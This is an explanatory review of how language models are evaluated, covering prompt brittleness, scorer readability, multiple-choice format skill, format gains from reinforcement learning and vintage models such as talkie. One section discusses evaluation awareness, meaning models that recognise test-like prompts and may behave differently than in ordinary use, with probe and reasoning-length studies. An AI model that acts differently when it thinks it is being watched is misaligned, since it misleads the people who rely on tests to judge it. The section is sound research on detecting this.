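| Second | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

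The overall average is 0.75, and each question's average differs from it by 0.25, so the item variance is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. The prompt variance is the average of 0 and 0.25, or 0.125. The total variance is 0.1875, so the brittleness is 0.125/0.1875, or two thirds.

By this measure, prompts accounted for roughly half of the variance for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. This share can be high even when hardly any answers change. A model that always gets 99 of 100 questions right, and gets the last one right under half of the wordings, has a brittleness of about 50%. Another model always gets 50 right and 40 wrong, and gets the other ten right under half of the wordings. It has ten times as many unstable answers, but its brittleness is only 10%, because the questions it always gets wrong add so much variance between items. Readers therefore need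 the prompt variance itself as well as its share.

The study also ran each condition only once, so its prompt variance includes random differences between runs as well as differences caused by the wording. Romanou and colleagues therefore treat this variance as an upper limit. For Claude, they reduced the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero. An evaluator could run each prompt several times to estimate the random part and subtract it.

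### How far the two studies conflict

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be mostly an artefact of scoring, while Romanou and colleagues conclude that it is a substantial property of the models. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions do. Hua and colleagues varied the template around a question but not the question's text. Paraphrasing, the nearest equivalent in Brittlebench, lowered scores by at most 1.2 points for every model except GPT-5 when the prompt had no solved examples. Most of the large losses came from typos, padding and added context, which Hua and colleagues did not test.

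Language models wrote the paraphrases in both studies. Romanou and colleagues suggest that this may have standardised the language and so made the questions easier for the tested models. Paraphrases written by people could therefore be harder.

The studies also measure different things. The standard deviation of accuracy measures how much the total score varies, while brittleness depends on how often individual answers change. If a new wording leads a model to get five questions right that it had missed and miss five that it had gotten right, its score stays the same even though ten answers changed.

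The same answers could produce both papers' results. In the human check of ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions had at least one verdict that differed from the others. Suppose a model takes a 1,000-question test with the same share of inconsistent questions. It always gets 830 questions right and 30 wrong, and it gets the other 140 right under half of the wordings, so its average accuracy is 90%. If the 140 questions vary independently, the standard deviation of the score is about 0.6 points, close to the half point that Hua and colleagues found. The prompt variance is 0.14 × 0.25 = 0.035 out of a total variance of 0.09, so the brittleness is 39%.

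Half is probably too pessimistic for those 140 questions. If the verdict on each changed under only one template in twelve, brittleness would be about 12%. Either way, the total score would be steady enough to compare this model with a clearly weaker one, but a single answer to one of the unstable questions would be weak evidence of what the model knows.

Typos and padding lower scores, but it is still disputed how much of the drop comes from models giving fewer right answers and how much comes from the scorer. Brittlebench's scorer reads only the letter inside an answer tag that the model has to write, and the paper doesn't report how many replies lacked a readable letter.

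### Answers the scorer cannot read

In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) had four open models answer 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks, five times each, in five "wrappers". A wrapper is the instructions and formatting around a question, such as a plain request for the answer or, at the other extreme, strict JSON. The Format Sensitivity Index is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy across the wrappers. A second index measures the same difference for the share of readable answers.

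| Model | Range of accuracy (points) | Range of readable answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4's result is about as large as the 2023 figure for LLaMA-2-13B, and its cause is mostly clear. When told to return JSON, Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies with the marks that open a code block. The scorer could parse only 2.8% of the answers wrapped this way, and it marked 0.7% of all answers as correct.

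Mehta also capped every reply at 24 tokens. That leaves little room for a block of code, and even less for the reasoning and answer that one wrapper asked for. With a longer limit, many of those answers might have been marked correct, as happened with Verma's word problems.

Across all combinations of model, benchmark and wrapper, accuracy and readability had a correlation of 0.825, partly because an unreadable answer counts as wrong. The correlation shows that readability dominated these scores, but not what the models would have scored if every answer had been readable. Dividing accuracy by readability doesn't recover that number either. For Phi-4 in JSON, it gives 0.7/2.8, or 25%, but this is based only on the few readable replies, which may not be typical of the rest.

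Some of Brittlebench's results seem to have the same problem. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 10.7% when the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks. Random guessing on these benchmarks would score around 20% to 25%, so a model that wrote a readable letter every time should rarely do that badly. Many of Llama's replies probably contained no letter that the scorer could find. Also in Brittlebench, Qwen3-32B scored 65% on the unaltered GSM8K word problems, while the smaller Qwen3-8B got about 90% of similar problems right in Verma's study under the best of three scoring rules.

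Scoring errors don't explain the whole drop, however. The comparison of Claude with and without written reasoning left out every question for which the software could not extract an answer, and the altered wording still lowered Claude's score by 2.4 to 2.8 points. That is much smaller than the headline figures, but it could determine which of two closely matched models scores higher.

Researchers can also mistake an improvement in answer format for a new ability. In 2026 Li and colleagues described a small "router" network that chooses which layers of a language model to skip or repeat for each question, and reported that it raised accuracy. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026) repeated the work in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* and found that, in the original set-up, the router raised accuracy only by correcting the format of the model's answers. In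 that set-up, using one fixed arrangement of layers for every question raised accuracy more. When their prompt already got the model to answer in the right format, the router's first choice was the model's ordinary sequence of layers.

### Factual questions and opinions

Evaluators also give models political questionnaires and treat the answers as evidence of the models' values. These questions have no right answer, so prompt sensitivity shows up as inconsistent answers. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared three sets of factual questions with three of opinion questions, using models from four families. For each question and type of change, they measured consistency as the share of versions that received the model's most common answer. If a model answers "agree" to nine of ten versions, its consistency is 0.9.

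| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent instructions | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |

Answers to opinion questions were less consistent in every row. The gap was widest when the layout changed and almost absent when synonyms replaced some of the words.

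Across all types of change, average consistency was 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for opinion questions. These averages include a seventh type, changing the order of the options, which had by far the lowest consistency (0.485 and 0.328). Those two figures may be too low, because the paper doesn't make clear whether shuffled letters were matched back to the options they stood for. If they weren't, a model that chose the same option every time would look inconsistent. Without this type, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, and the gap between factual and opinion questions shrinks from about six points to about five.

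Part of the remaining gap may come from the answer scales. A model that moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as having changed its answer, although its opinion has barely changed. Factual questions usually have no such neighbouring answers. Kamal and colleagues recommend treating a single reply to a political question as a stable belief only if it stays the same when the prompt changes. Judging by their table, this check matters most for layout and labels, which researchers are least likely to think of as part of the question.

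### Averages, minimums and maximums over prompts

The usual remedy for prompt sensitivity is to ask every question with several prompts and summarise the results. Which model looks better can depend on the choice of summary. Here are two imaginary models tested with four prompts.

| Model | Accuracy with each prompt | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 79%, 78%, 77% | 78.5% | 77% | 80% |
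| B | 90%, 88%, 86%, 30% | 73.5% | 30% | 90% |

An average estimates how well a model would do for someone who picked one of these prompts at random. It is useful for a product whose users write in many ways, provided the prompts resemble what those users write. Twelve paraphrases written by one language model may not resemble it. Adding prompts that the model does worse on also lowers the average, even though the model is the same. Romanou and colleagues make the same point about their brittleness scores.

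A model's lowest score across equivalent prompts measures its reliability. Romanou and colleagues describe an argument by Cao and colleagues that this score is a lower bound on the model's capability and is more informative than the average. The lowest score may well matter most to a hospital that can't control how its staff phrase their questions. But it is weak evidence about knowledge, because one prompt that makes the answers unreadable is enough to ruin it. Model B may have scored 30% because it misunderstood the fourth prompt, or only because it put its answers in the wrong place.

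A model's highest score across prompts is usually the best guide to whether it has an ability at all. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, one set of conditions is enough, so Model B's 90% is good evidence that it can do the task, regardless of its score on the fourth prompt.

The highest score across a set of prompts is biased upwards, though, because it's likely to be one that chance has raised. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70% with each of 20 prompts, and an evaluator tests each prompt on its own random sample of 100 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, and the best of the 20 will typically be near 79%. Using the same questions for every prompt reduces this bias, since a hard sample then lowers all the scores together, but doesn't remove it.

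Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, showed that the top-ranked prompt can change with the sample of questions. They tested 20 prompts with three small open models on five random samples of questions from GSM8K and MMLU. Qwen2.5-7B's rankings of the prompts on MMLU agreed well between samples of 200 questions, with an average correlation of 0.86, but four different prompts came first across the five samples. For Mistral-7B, a different prompt came first in each sample. The bad prompts consistently ranked low, but the good ones scored too similarly to tell which was best.

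They also tried subtracting a penalty for variable scores from each prompt's average, then choosing the prompt with the highest result. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 22.8% to 31.2% with samples of 50 questions, but lowered it from 29.4% to 27.4% with samples of 100. Choosing the best prompt on one set of questions and reporting its score on another corrects the bias more dependably.

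An evaluator should also avoid taking the maximum score across prompts separately for each question, because that rewards guessing, just as allowing repeated attempts at a multiple-choice question does. The maximum is informative only when it is the score of a single prompt used on the whole test.

Giving two models the same prompt controls the wording but may handicap one of them. Giving each model its own best prompt is closer to a species-fair comparison, as long as the evaluator searches equally hard for both prompts. Mehta recommends reporting the average and range of scores. If evaluators also report the share of readable answers for each prompt, readers can make either comparison and see whether a low score came from wrong answers or unreadable ones.

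## Is answering in the test's format a skill of its own?

A model may lose marks because it has had little practice at the kind of answer a test requires, even when the scorer reads every answer correctly. Multiple-choice questions are well suited to checking for this effect because an evaluator can ask the same question in several ways and compare the results.

### Three ways to ask one question

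Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) propose *OLMES*, a standard for testing base models. They use the example of a multiple-choice school science question that asks whether Earth's core is mostly basalt, iron, magma or quartz.

Letter scoring and cloze scoring are both forms of log-likelihood scoring. Letter scoring compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D after a prompt that lists the options. Cloze scoring compares the probabilities of the answers themselves, such as "basalt" and "iron", after a prompt that contains only the question. In answer matching, the model also gets only the question, but it writes its own answer, which a program or another language model compares with the correct one.

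Here are invented probabilities for a small base model.

| Option | Its letter | The word after the question | The word after "Answer:" alone | Ratio of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 100 |
| B. iron | 0.25 | 0.030 | 0.0010 | 30 |
| C. magma | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.0005 | 40 |
| D. quartz | 0.15 | 0.002 | 0.0001 | 20 |

Letter scoring gives the wrong answer, basalt, and cloze scoring gives the right one, iron. But iron is a common word, and cloze scoring favours common words and short answers. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the answer's log-probability by its length, or by dividing the answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question. The second correction gives basalt again. If the same model writes "an alloy of iron and nickel", a human marker would probably accept it, but software that looks for exactly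 "iron" would not.

Gu and colleagues found that no single correction worked best on every benchmark, so their standard specifies one for each. Cloze scoring also cannot handle an option such as "none of the above", which means nothing without the other options. Letter scoring avoids these problems, but it requires the model to connect each answer with its letter.

### Linking an answer to its letter

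Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, call this ability symbol binding. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, in that order, and it favoured A. When they reversed the order, it still favoured A, which now stood for French beans.

One way to measure symbol binding, the ability to link each answer option to its letter, is to put a question's options in every possible order and record how often the model chooses its most frequent answer. Four options have 24 orders. A model that always chooses A picks each answer in six of them, so it scores 25%. GPT-2, an older model, scored close to 25%. The measure ignores whether the answers are right, so a model could score 100% without knowing any of the right answers.

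OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further on following instructions to make InstructGPT, and on computer code to make Codex. Robinson and colleagues compared all three models on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

| Model | Best cloze score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Codex was twice as accurate as GPT-3 under letter scoring but only eight points better under cloze scoring. Training on Python files is unlikely to have taught it much elementary science, but programs constantly use short names to stand for values, which may help a model learn symbol binding. Training on code was not enough by itself, though, since a version of GPT-2 trained on code did little better than the original. Part of Codex's advantage in letter scoring may also come from having the options in the prompt, where it can compare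 them.

A question that requires no knowledge can isolate symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) uses items such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with four labelled colours as options. A model that chooses the wrong letter almost certainly has trouble with the format. Ordinary training on multiple-choice questions may not fix this. In *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors* (2024), Xue, Hu and colleagues found that models still favoured some options because of how the choices were presented. Training the models on the wording of the options as well as the letters reduced this bias.

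The scoring method can also change how two models compare. Gu and colleagues collected published scores on ARC-Challenge. With cloze scoring and 25 solved examples, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and the newer Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%, a gap of less than one point. With letter scoring and the same number of examples, they scored 67.6% and 78.6%, a gap of 11 points.

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the OLMES standard, under which evaluators test each model in both letter and cloze formats and keep the better score. This is a sensible way to find out what a small base model can do, because it may know many answers and still be unable to choose a letter. However, one model's letter score may then appear next to another's cloze score, and the difference between them partly reflects skill at answering by letter. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and few current models would have trouble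 with the corn question.

### Giving every model the same practice

Llama 3 8B may have done better with letters because it knew more science or because it had more practice at multiple choice. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) describes a way to separate these explanations. The paper uses "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a kind of test when training a model, such as adding question-and-answer data to the base training. This is not cheating, as training on the test's own questions would be, but some developers do much more of it than others.

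They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from about then began to mention instruction data in base training. Then they fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is the computation used to train it, and $r$ is the accuracy expected from guessing. Scores start to rise above guessing when $\log C$ reaches $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

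Next, they trained all 56 models on the same practice questions before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Older models had improved far more from the practice, and some rose from scores near chance to well above it.

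After the practice, scores still rose with computation, and the equation fitted them more closely than before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how far newer models had raised the best accuracy available for a given amount of computation. After the practice, this improvement was five to six times smaller, but not zero. Newer models can also need much less computation to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but has almost nine times as many parameters.

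Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models mathematics as well as the format, just as the combined lesson in the Maya example taught the children patterns as well as multiple choice. If so, the older models caught up on GSM8K partly by learning what the test was meant to measure.

The MMLU result is better evidence for a separate skill, because changing only the format had the same effect as practice. With cloze scoring, the newer models' lead on MMLU fell to less than a point. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no significant lead with cloze scoring, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions were multiple choice. Practice on multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks then removed most of that lead. Newer models were better at multiple choice but, at equal computation, did not appear to know more.

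Practice also lowered the model size at which abilities seemed to appear. Without practice, older models first scored above guessing on MMLU at around the size of Pythia 6.9B. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so at around the size of Pythia 410M, which has about one seventeenth of the parameters. Hu and Frank's higher-demand tests similarly hid abilities in small models.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that giving models equal practice takes extra computation, and that suitable practice data may not exist or may belong to a company that keeps it private.

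### Reinforcement learning and the answer box

A model can also pick up a test's format from training meant to teach something else. Developers often train a model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using a program to check each final answer. Many then report that the model has also improved on other subjects, which suggests that it has learned to reason better in general.

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) examined how much of this improvement was real. The mathematics training rewards models for putting their final answer in a box, using a typesetting command. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." After reinforcement learning, it ended with a boxed B. Both answers are correct, but scoring software that reads only boxes marks the first wrong and the second right.

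Lyu scored the same stored replies twice, once with software copied from public code and once with a more flexible program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either place. On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain for this pair of models was 30.6 points with a scorer that read only boxes and 9.8 with the flexible program. Across four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters and three multiple-choice benchmarks, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public scorers and 4.0 with the flexible one. About 82% of the reported gain therefore came from the format. The estimate was 77% when language models read a sample of the replies without being told which model wrote them.

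Even when the prompt asked for the answer in a box, 79% of the gain still came from the format, because the trained models followed the request more often than the base models did.

Reinforcement learning may still have taught the models something, since some of the gain survived in the pooled results, and on a pair of 32-billion-parameter models almost none of it came from the format. On mathematics benchmarks, 96% to 97% of the readable answers were in boxes both before and after training, so moving answers into boxes cannot explain much improvement there. Lyu also applied some of the scorers to benchmarks that the scorers' makers don't use them on, so the 82% is not an estimate of how much developers' published results are inflated.

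Earlier work that Lyu describes gives a less favourable picture of the gains in mathematics. In 2025, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding a model merely for producing a box improved its score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, about half as much as rewarding right answers did. Lyu's finding that nearly all readable answers there were already boxed seems to conflict with this, but it may not, because Lyu's percentages leave out replies with no readable answer, and a reward for boxes may teach a model to finish its working and give one.

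Poorly run baselines can exaggerate gains too. Chandak and colleagues compared the base model scores reported in seven reinforcement learning papers with official scores for the same models. They argued that part of the reported improvement came from measuring the base models badly. For instance, if a base model can score 60% but is measured at 45%, and the trained model scores 62%, the paper will report a gain of 17 points when the real gain is two.

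### Training on several formats

If answering in a format is a separate skill, practice in one format should help little with others. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*. They turned 11,842 multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions with the same content, and wrote three versions of each. A model counted as solving an item in a given format if it answered at least two of the three versions correctly.

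They then trained the open model GLM4-9B in different ways and tested it on items it had not seen. The "mixed" training below used all four formats for a random 30% of the training items and multiple choice for the rest. The multiple-choice-only training used the same number of examples.

| Training | Multiple choice | Open questions | Right in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
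| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Mixed | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
| All items in all four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training a model on multiple-choice questions raised its multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve its score on open questions. An evaluator who used only multiple choice would rank that model first, although the model trained on all four formats scored 7.6 points higher on open questions. This is good evidence that skill with a format can improve while knowledge stays the same. Training on all four formats helped less on a separate benchmark, where it raised accuracy on open tasks by only 1.2 points.

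Liu and colleagues also report that the untrained model solved 76.7% of items in at least one format, but guessing inflates this number, so it doesn't show that the model knew most of the answers. A model that guessed afresh every time would solve half of the true-or-false items and about 16% of those with four options, so it would solve 58% of items in at least one of those two formats. Solving an item in all four formats by luck is much less likely. GLM4-32B, a larger model, solved 26.0% of items in all four formats without any extra training, more than the smaller model did after extra training.

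### When a familiar format flatters the model

The gap between 47.7% on multiple choice and 26.6% on open questions could also come largely from guessing. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed at random among four options for the rest would score 47.5% on multiple choice. Guessing may not explain the whole gap, because some of the original questions have more than four options, which makes a random guess less likely to be right. But the untrained model probably knew fewer of the answers than its multiple-choice score suggests.

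Models can do better than random guessing by using clues in the options. Suppose the options are 1789, 1798, 1689 and 1889. Someone who hasn't seen the question might choose 1789, because each of the other dates looks like a small alteration of it. Liu and colleagues cite work by Balepur and colleagues on how models choose among the options without seeing the question. They also cite work suggesting that models sometimes succeed by picking the least wrong option.

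An evaluator can check for such clues by giving the model the options without the questions. If it scores 40% on a four-option test, it is scoring 15 points above chance from the options alone. A score of 45% with the questions would then be little evidence of knowledge, but 90% would still be strong evidence, since the clues could account for less than half of that score.

Memorised questions also make a model look more able than it is. If a benchmark was in the training text, the model may remember that the answer to a particular question is B. Changing the order of the options exposes this kind of memory, but the evaluator also needs new questions of similar difficulty as a control. Suppose reordering the options lowers a model's score from 85% to 68% on published questions, but only from 67% to 66% on new ones. The 1-point drop on new questions shows that reordering itself has little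 effect on the model, so the 17-point drop on published ones suggests that it had memorised letters. A model that had memorised the words of the answers would not lose marks when the options were reordered, but it would still score higher on the published questions than on the new ones.

Memorisation probably does not explain the newer models' lead in the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. Memorised MMLU answers would not explain why the same lead appeared on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag only after the researchers changed the format. But the researchers could not check the training data directly, and they note that methods for detecting memorised questions work only some of the time.

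Answer matching removes lucky guesses and the clues in the answer options, so it usually produces lower scores. It can also reverse a ranking, as it did for the models that Liu and colleagues trained. But its accuracy depends on the marker. In their study, a panel of three language models marked the open answers, and its marks agreed with people's on about 95% of a sample of 200 replies. If such a panel mismarked 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a model with a true score of 25% would get 27.5%.

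Many questions also need their answer options. Without the list, "Which of the following is a metal?" has dozens of right answers. Liu and colleagues kept only items that at least three of four language models judged suitable for rewriting. Their results therefore apply to questions with one clear answer, and are weaker evidence about questions that ask for the best of several defensible choices.

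### Test-like format as a signal

Multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary conversations with a model, so their format may indicate that the model is being tested. A model that recognises a test might behave differently than in normal use, so some researchers have looked for this recognition by training probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. A probe typically learns to distinguish benchmark questions from users' requests, which differ in format as well as purpose.

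In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated awareness of being evaluated from sensitivity to a question's format. She trained probes on the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had another language model rewrite ordinary requests as benchmark questions. The table shows how often the probes classified each kind of text as an evaluation.

| Text | Probe trained in the usual way | Probe trained on all four kinds of text |
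|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |

The usual probe responded to format. It classified almost all the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the conversational test items. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect on its classifications.

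The second probe seems to have learned the difference between testing and ordinary use, but it may instead be detecting the source or length of the text, because all its conversational test items came from one collection of dialogues and were shorter than the ordinary requests. It is also debatable whether 94.5% is an error rate, since a request with four lettered options looks like a test question and a model would have good reason to treat it as one. The study covers one fairly small model and measures its internal states, not whether it behaved differently.

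In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open model GPT-OSS-20B the same arithmetic problems in test-like wording, which asked for working, and in casual wording, which asked only for the answer. With test-like wording, the model's reasoning was 363 characters longer at the medium reasoning setting and 296 longer at the high one. The share of replies containing only the answer fell by about 40 percentage points. Accuracy rose by two points at the medium setting and 12 at the high one, but with 50 runs per condition, even the larger difference could be chance.

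The test-like prompts asked for steps, so the longer replies may show only that the model followed instructions. A cleaner comparison would have asked for the same kind of answer in both versions and mentioned an exam in only one. On 19 code-repair tasks, both versions did ask for the same thing, a corrected program inside a particular wrapper. At the high reasoning setting, test-like wording raised the share of replies with the right wrapper by 26 percentage points, or about five replies, but did not change how many programs passed the content checks.

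## How can a system be tested on words that were rare or absent in its training?

Changing a question's layout doesn't change its words, most of which are common in a model's training text. Vintage language models allow a harder test because researchers train them only on text written before a chosen date. If that date is before laptops were invented, a question about a laptop uses a word that was absent from the training text for a thing that did not yet exist.

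According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question. This approach would, however, take far fewer resources.

### A model from 1930 and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, the largest vintage model its makers know of. They trained the 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, with the same architecture and amount of computation, so any difference between the two models' scores should come from their training data.

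On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests, although the two were similar on basic language understanding and numeracy. The twin had a clear lead on knowledge, but that lead roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would be anachronistic in 1930.

Because talkie's training text contained no facts about transistors, a wrong answer about them shows that it lacks that knowledge, not that it is bad at learning facts from text. A modern quiz doesn't distinguish between these two problems, so it is a poor measure of how well talkie learned from its training text.

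Levine and colleagues don't explain how they decided which questions were anachronistic. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe in more detail the filtering for their vintage model, TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They had a modern language model select the prompts that a system trained only on historical text could plausibly answer. It kept 376 of the 805 prompts in one popular test of instruction following and 263 of the 541 in another, rejecting more than half of each.

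A filter for new words will miss old words whose meaning has changed. *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?* (2025), a study of historical science and patents, gives the example of "fire engine", which once meant a steam engine. In 1930, a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Both terms would pass a check against a list of period vocabulary, so a vintage model could give a sensible answer to a different question from the one the evaluator meant.

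### Explaining the rest of the gap

About half of the twin's lead on knowledge remained after the filtering. Levine and colleagues suspect that errors in the scanned text and differences in subject matter explain the rest of the gap. A third possible cause is that the remaining questions are in modern English, even when their topics are old.

If talkie learned less because of bad scans or missing subjects, its lower score is accurate, but if modern wording is the obstacle, the test understates how much it learned.

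Levine and colleagues tested only the effect of scanning. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to read every page from an image, and it often garbled the words. One scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* turned "green" into "^reen". In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues trained models on machine transcriptions of pre-1931 texts and on human transcriptions of the same texts. The machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the "learning efficiency" of the human ones. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

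This is good evidence that scanning errors harm learning. But Levine and colleagues don't estimate how much the loss of efficiency lowers scores on the knowledge tests, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap scanning errors explain. They also report no experiment on the effect of subject matter. They could test this by training another twin on modern text with the same mix of law reports, newspapers and novels as talkie's library.

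Luo and colleagues used HellaSwag to test the effect of wording. In this benchmark, a model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options. They first removed questions that depended on modern topics, leaving 5,362 of the 10,042, on subjects such as cooking, fishing and family life. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern model, rewrite questions in older prose, which yielded 2,048 questions. "Baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

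| Model | Original questions | Timeless topics only | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 65.9% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL (modern) | 48.8% | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 49.8% | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 36.1% | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 (text up to 1900) | 32.3% | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Removing modern topics made almost no difference, but rewriting the questions cut Qwen3-4B's lead over TypewriterLM from 30 points to 14. The rewritten set is less than half the size of the filtered one, so its questions may be easier or harder, but that can't fully explain the smaller lead. An easier set should have helped every model, but the modern models got worse while the vintage ones improved.

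Talkie's results were different. Removing modern topics raised its score by a statistically significant 1.4 points. Rewriting added another 1.1 points, but that gain could be chance. Luo and colleagues aimed for the prose of about 1800, which may differ from most of talkie's training text nearly as much as modern English does. HellaSwag also tests common sense rather than knowledge, so modern wording could still explain some of talkie's lost marks on knowledge questions.

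### Questions from the period itself

Another solution is to build the test from old texts. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) takes 866 questions from 187 English texts published between 1831 and 1930, including textbooks, diaries and trial records. The right answers are passages from the texts, because people alive today can't reliably write as someone in 1870 would have.

Underwood and colleagues used log-likelihood scoring for models whose probabilities they could read. On questions of knowledge and inference, talkie scored 44.0% and its modern twin 34.1%. The twin leads on a modern quiz but trails talkie on a period one, so which model "knows more" depends on which period's knowledge the test samples.

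When the task was to restore a missing phrase or sentence, talkie's lead was even larger, at 39.5% to 18.2%, but this is weaker evidence of understanding. Some of the wrong answers were in modern style, and Underwood and colleagues point out that the answers in this task are long enough for style to determine which one a model rates as most probable. The twin may have understood the passage and still given a higher probability to a wrong answer in modern English. Period questions can therefore understate a modern model's ability, just as modern questions can understate a vintage model's.

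The results changed again when the models had to write their own answers. The instruction-tuned version of talkie scored 22.6% on knowledge and only 6.3% on missing phrases and sentences, while GPT-6 Astra, a current reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 96.1% and 93.0%. Underwood and colleagues think talkie's training in following instructions left it unable to handle tasks as complex as filling in a gap.

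Even so, that training helped a lot with simpler questions. Luo and colleagues asked talkie about 719 historical events from before its cutoff, and counted an answer as correct if it gave the year and some information not in the question. The base model got 2.9% right and the instruction-tuned version got 34.5%. Levine and colleagues built some of the tuning examples from encyclopedias, so the tuned model may have picked up a few new facts, but most of the improvement probably came from learning how to answer questions.

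When Underwood and colleagues compared the probabilities of answers to knowledge questions, however, the tuned version scored 25.1% and the base model scored 44.0%. An evaluator who tests only one version of talkie, or scores it in only one way, could badly misjudge its knowledge.

A vintage model also doesn't always answer as if the current year were its cutoff year. The historian Benjamin Breen tried talkie before its release, and reports in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) that he asked it the year 100 times and got a median answer of about 1860. When he asked who was president of the United States, it sometimes said Herbert Hoover, but one reply named James Buchanan, who left office in 1861. That reply is wrong for 1930, but it doesn't show that the model lacks information about Hoover.

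An evaluator can avoid this confusion by putting the date in the question. Every question in Chronologic comes with a description of its source, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. When Underwood and colleagues shuffled these descriptions between questions, GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points, so the model was using them.

### Teaching a 1930 model to program

Levine and colleagues also tested vintage models on HumanEval, whose tasks require short programs in Python. Nobody in 1930 could have taken this test, because Python first appeared in 1991. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples. A model got 100 attempts at each problem and passed if at least one was correct.

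The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly as they got larger. Every program they got right was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

The most interesting success was a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for the function that decodes it. The encoder numbers the letters from 0 to 25, adds 5, and takes the remainder after dividing by 26. It therefore turns *x*, which is number 23, into *c*:

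$$(23 + 5) \bmod 26 = 2$$

The vintage model copied the encoder and changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus:

$$(2 - 5) \bmod 26 = 23$$

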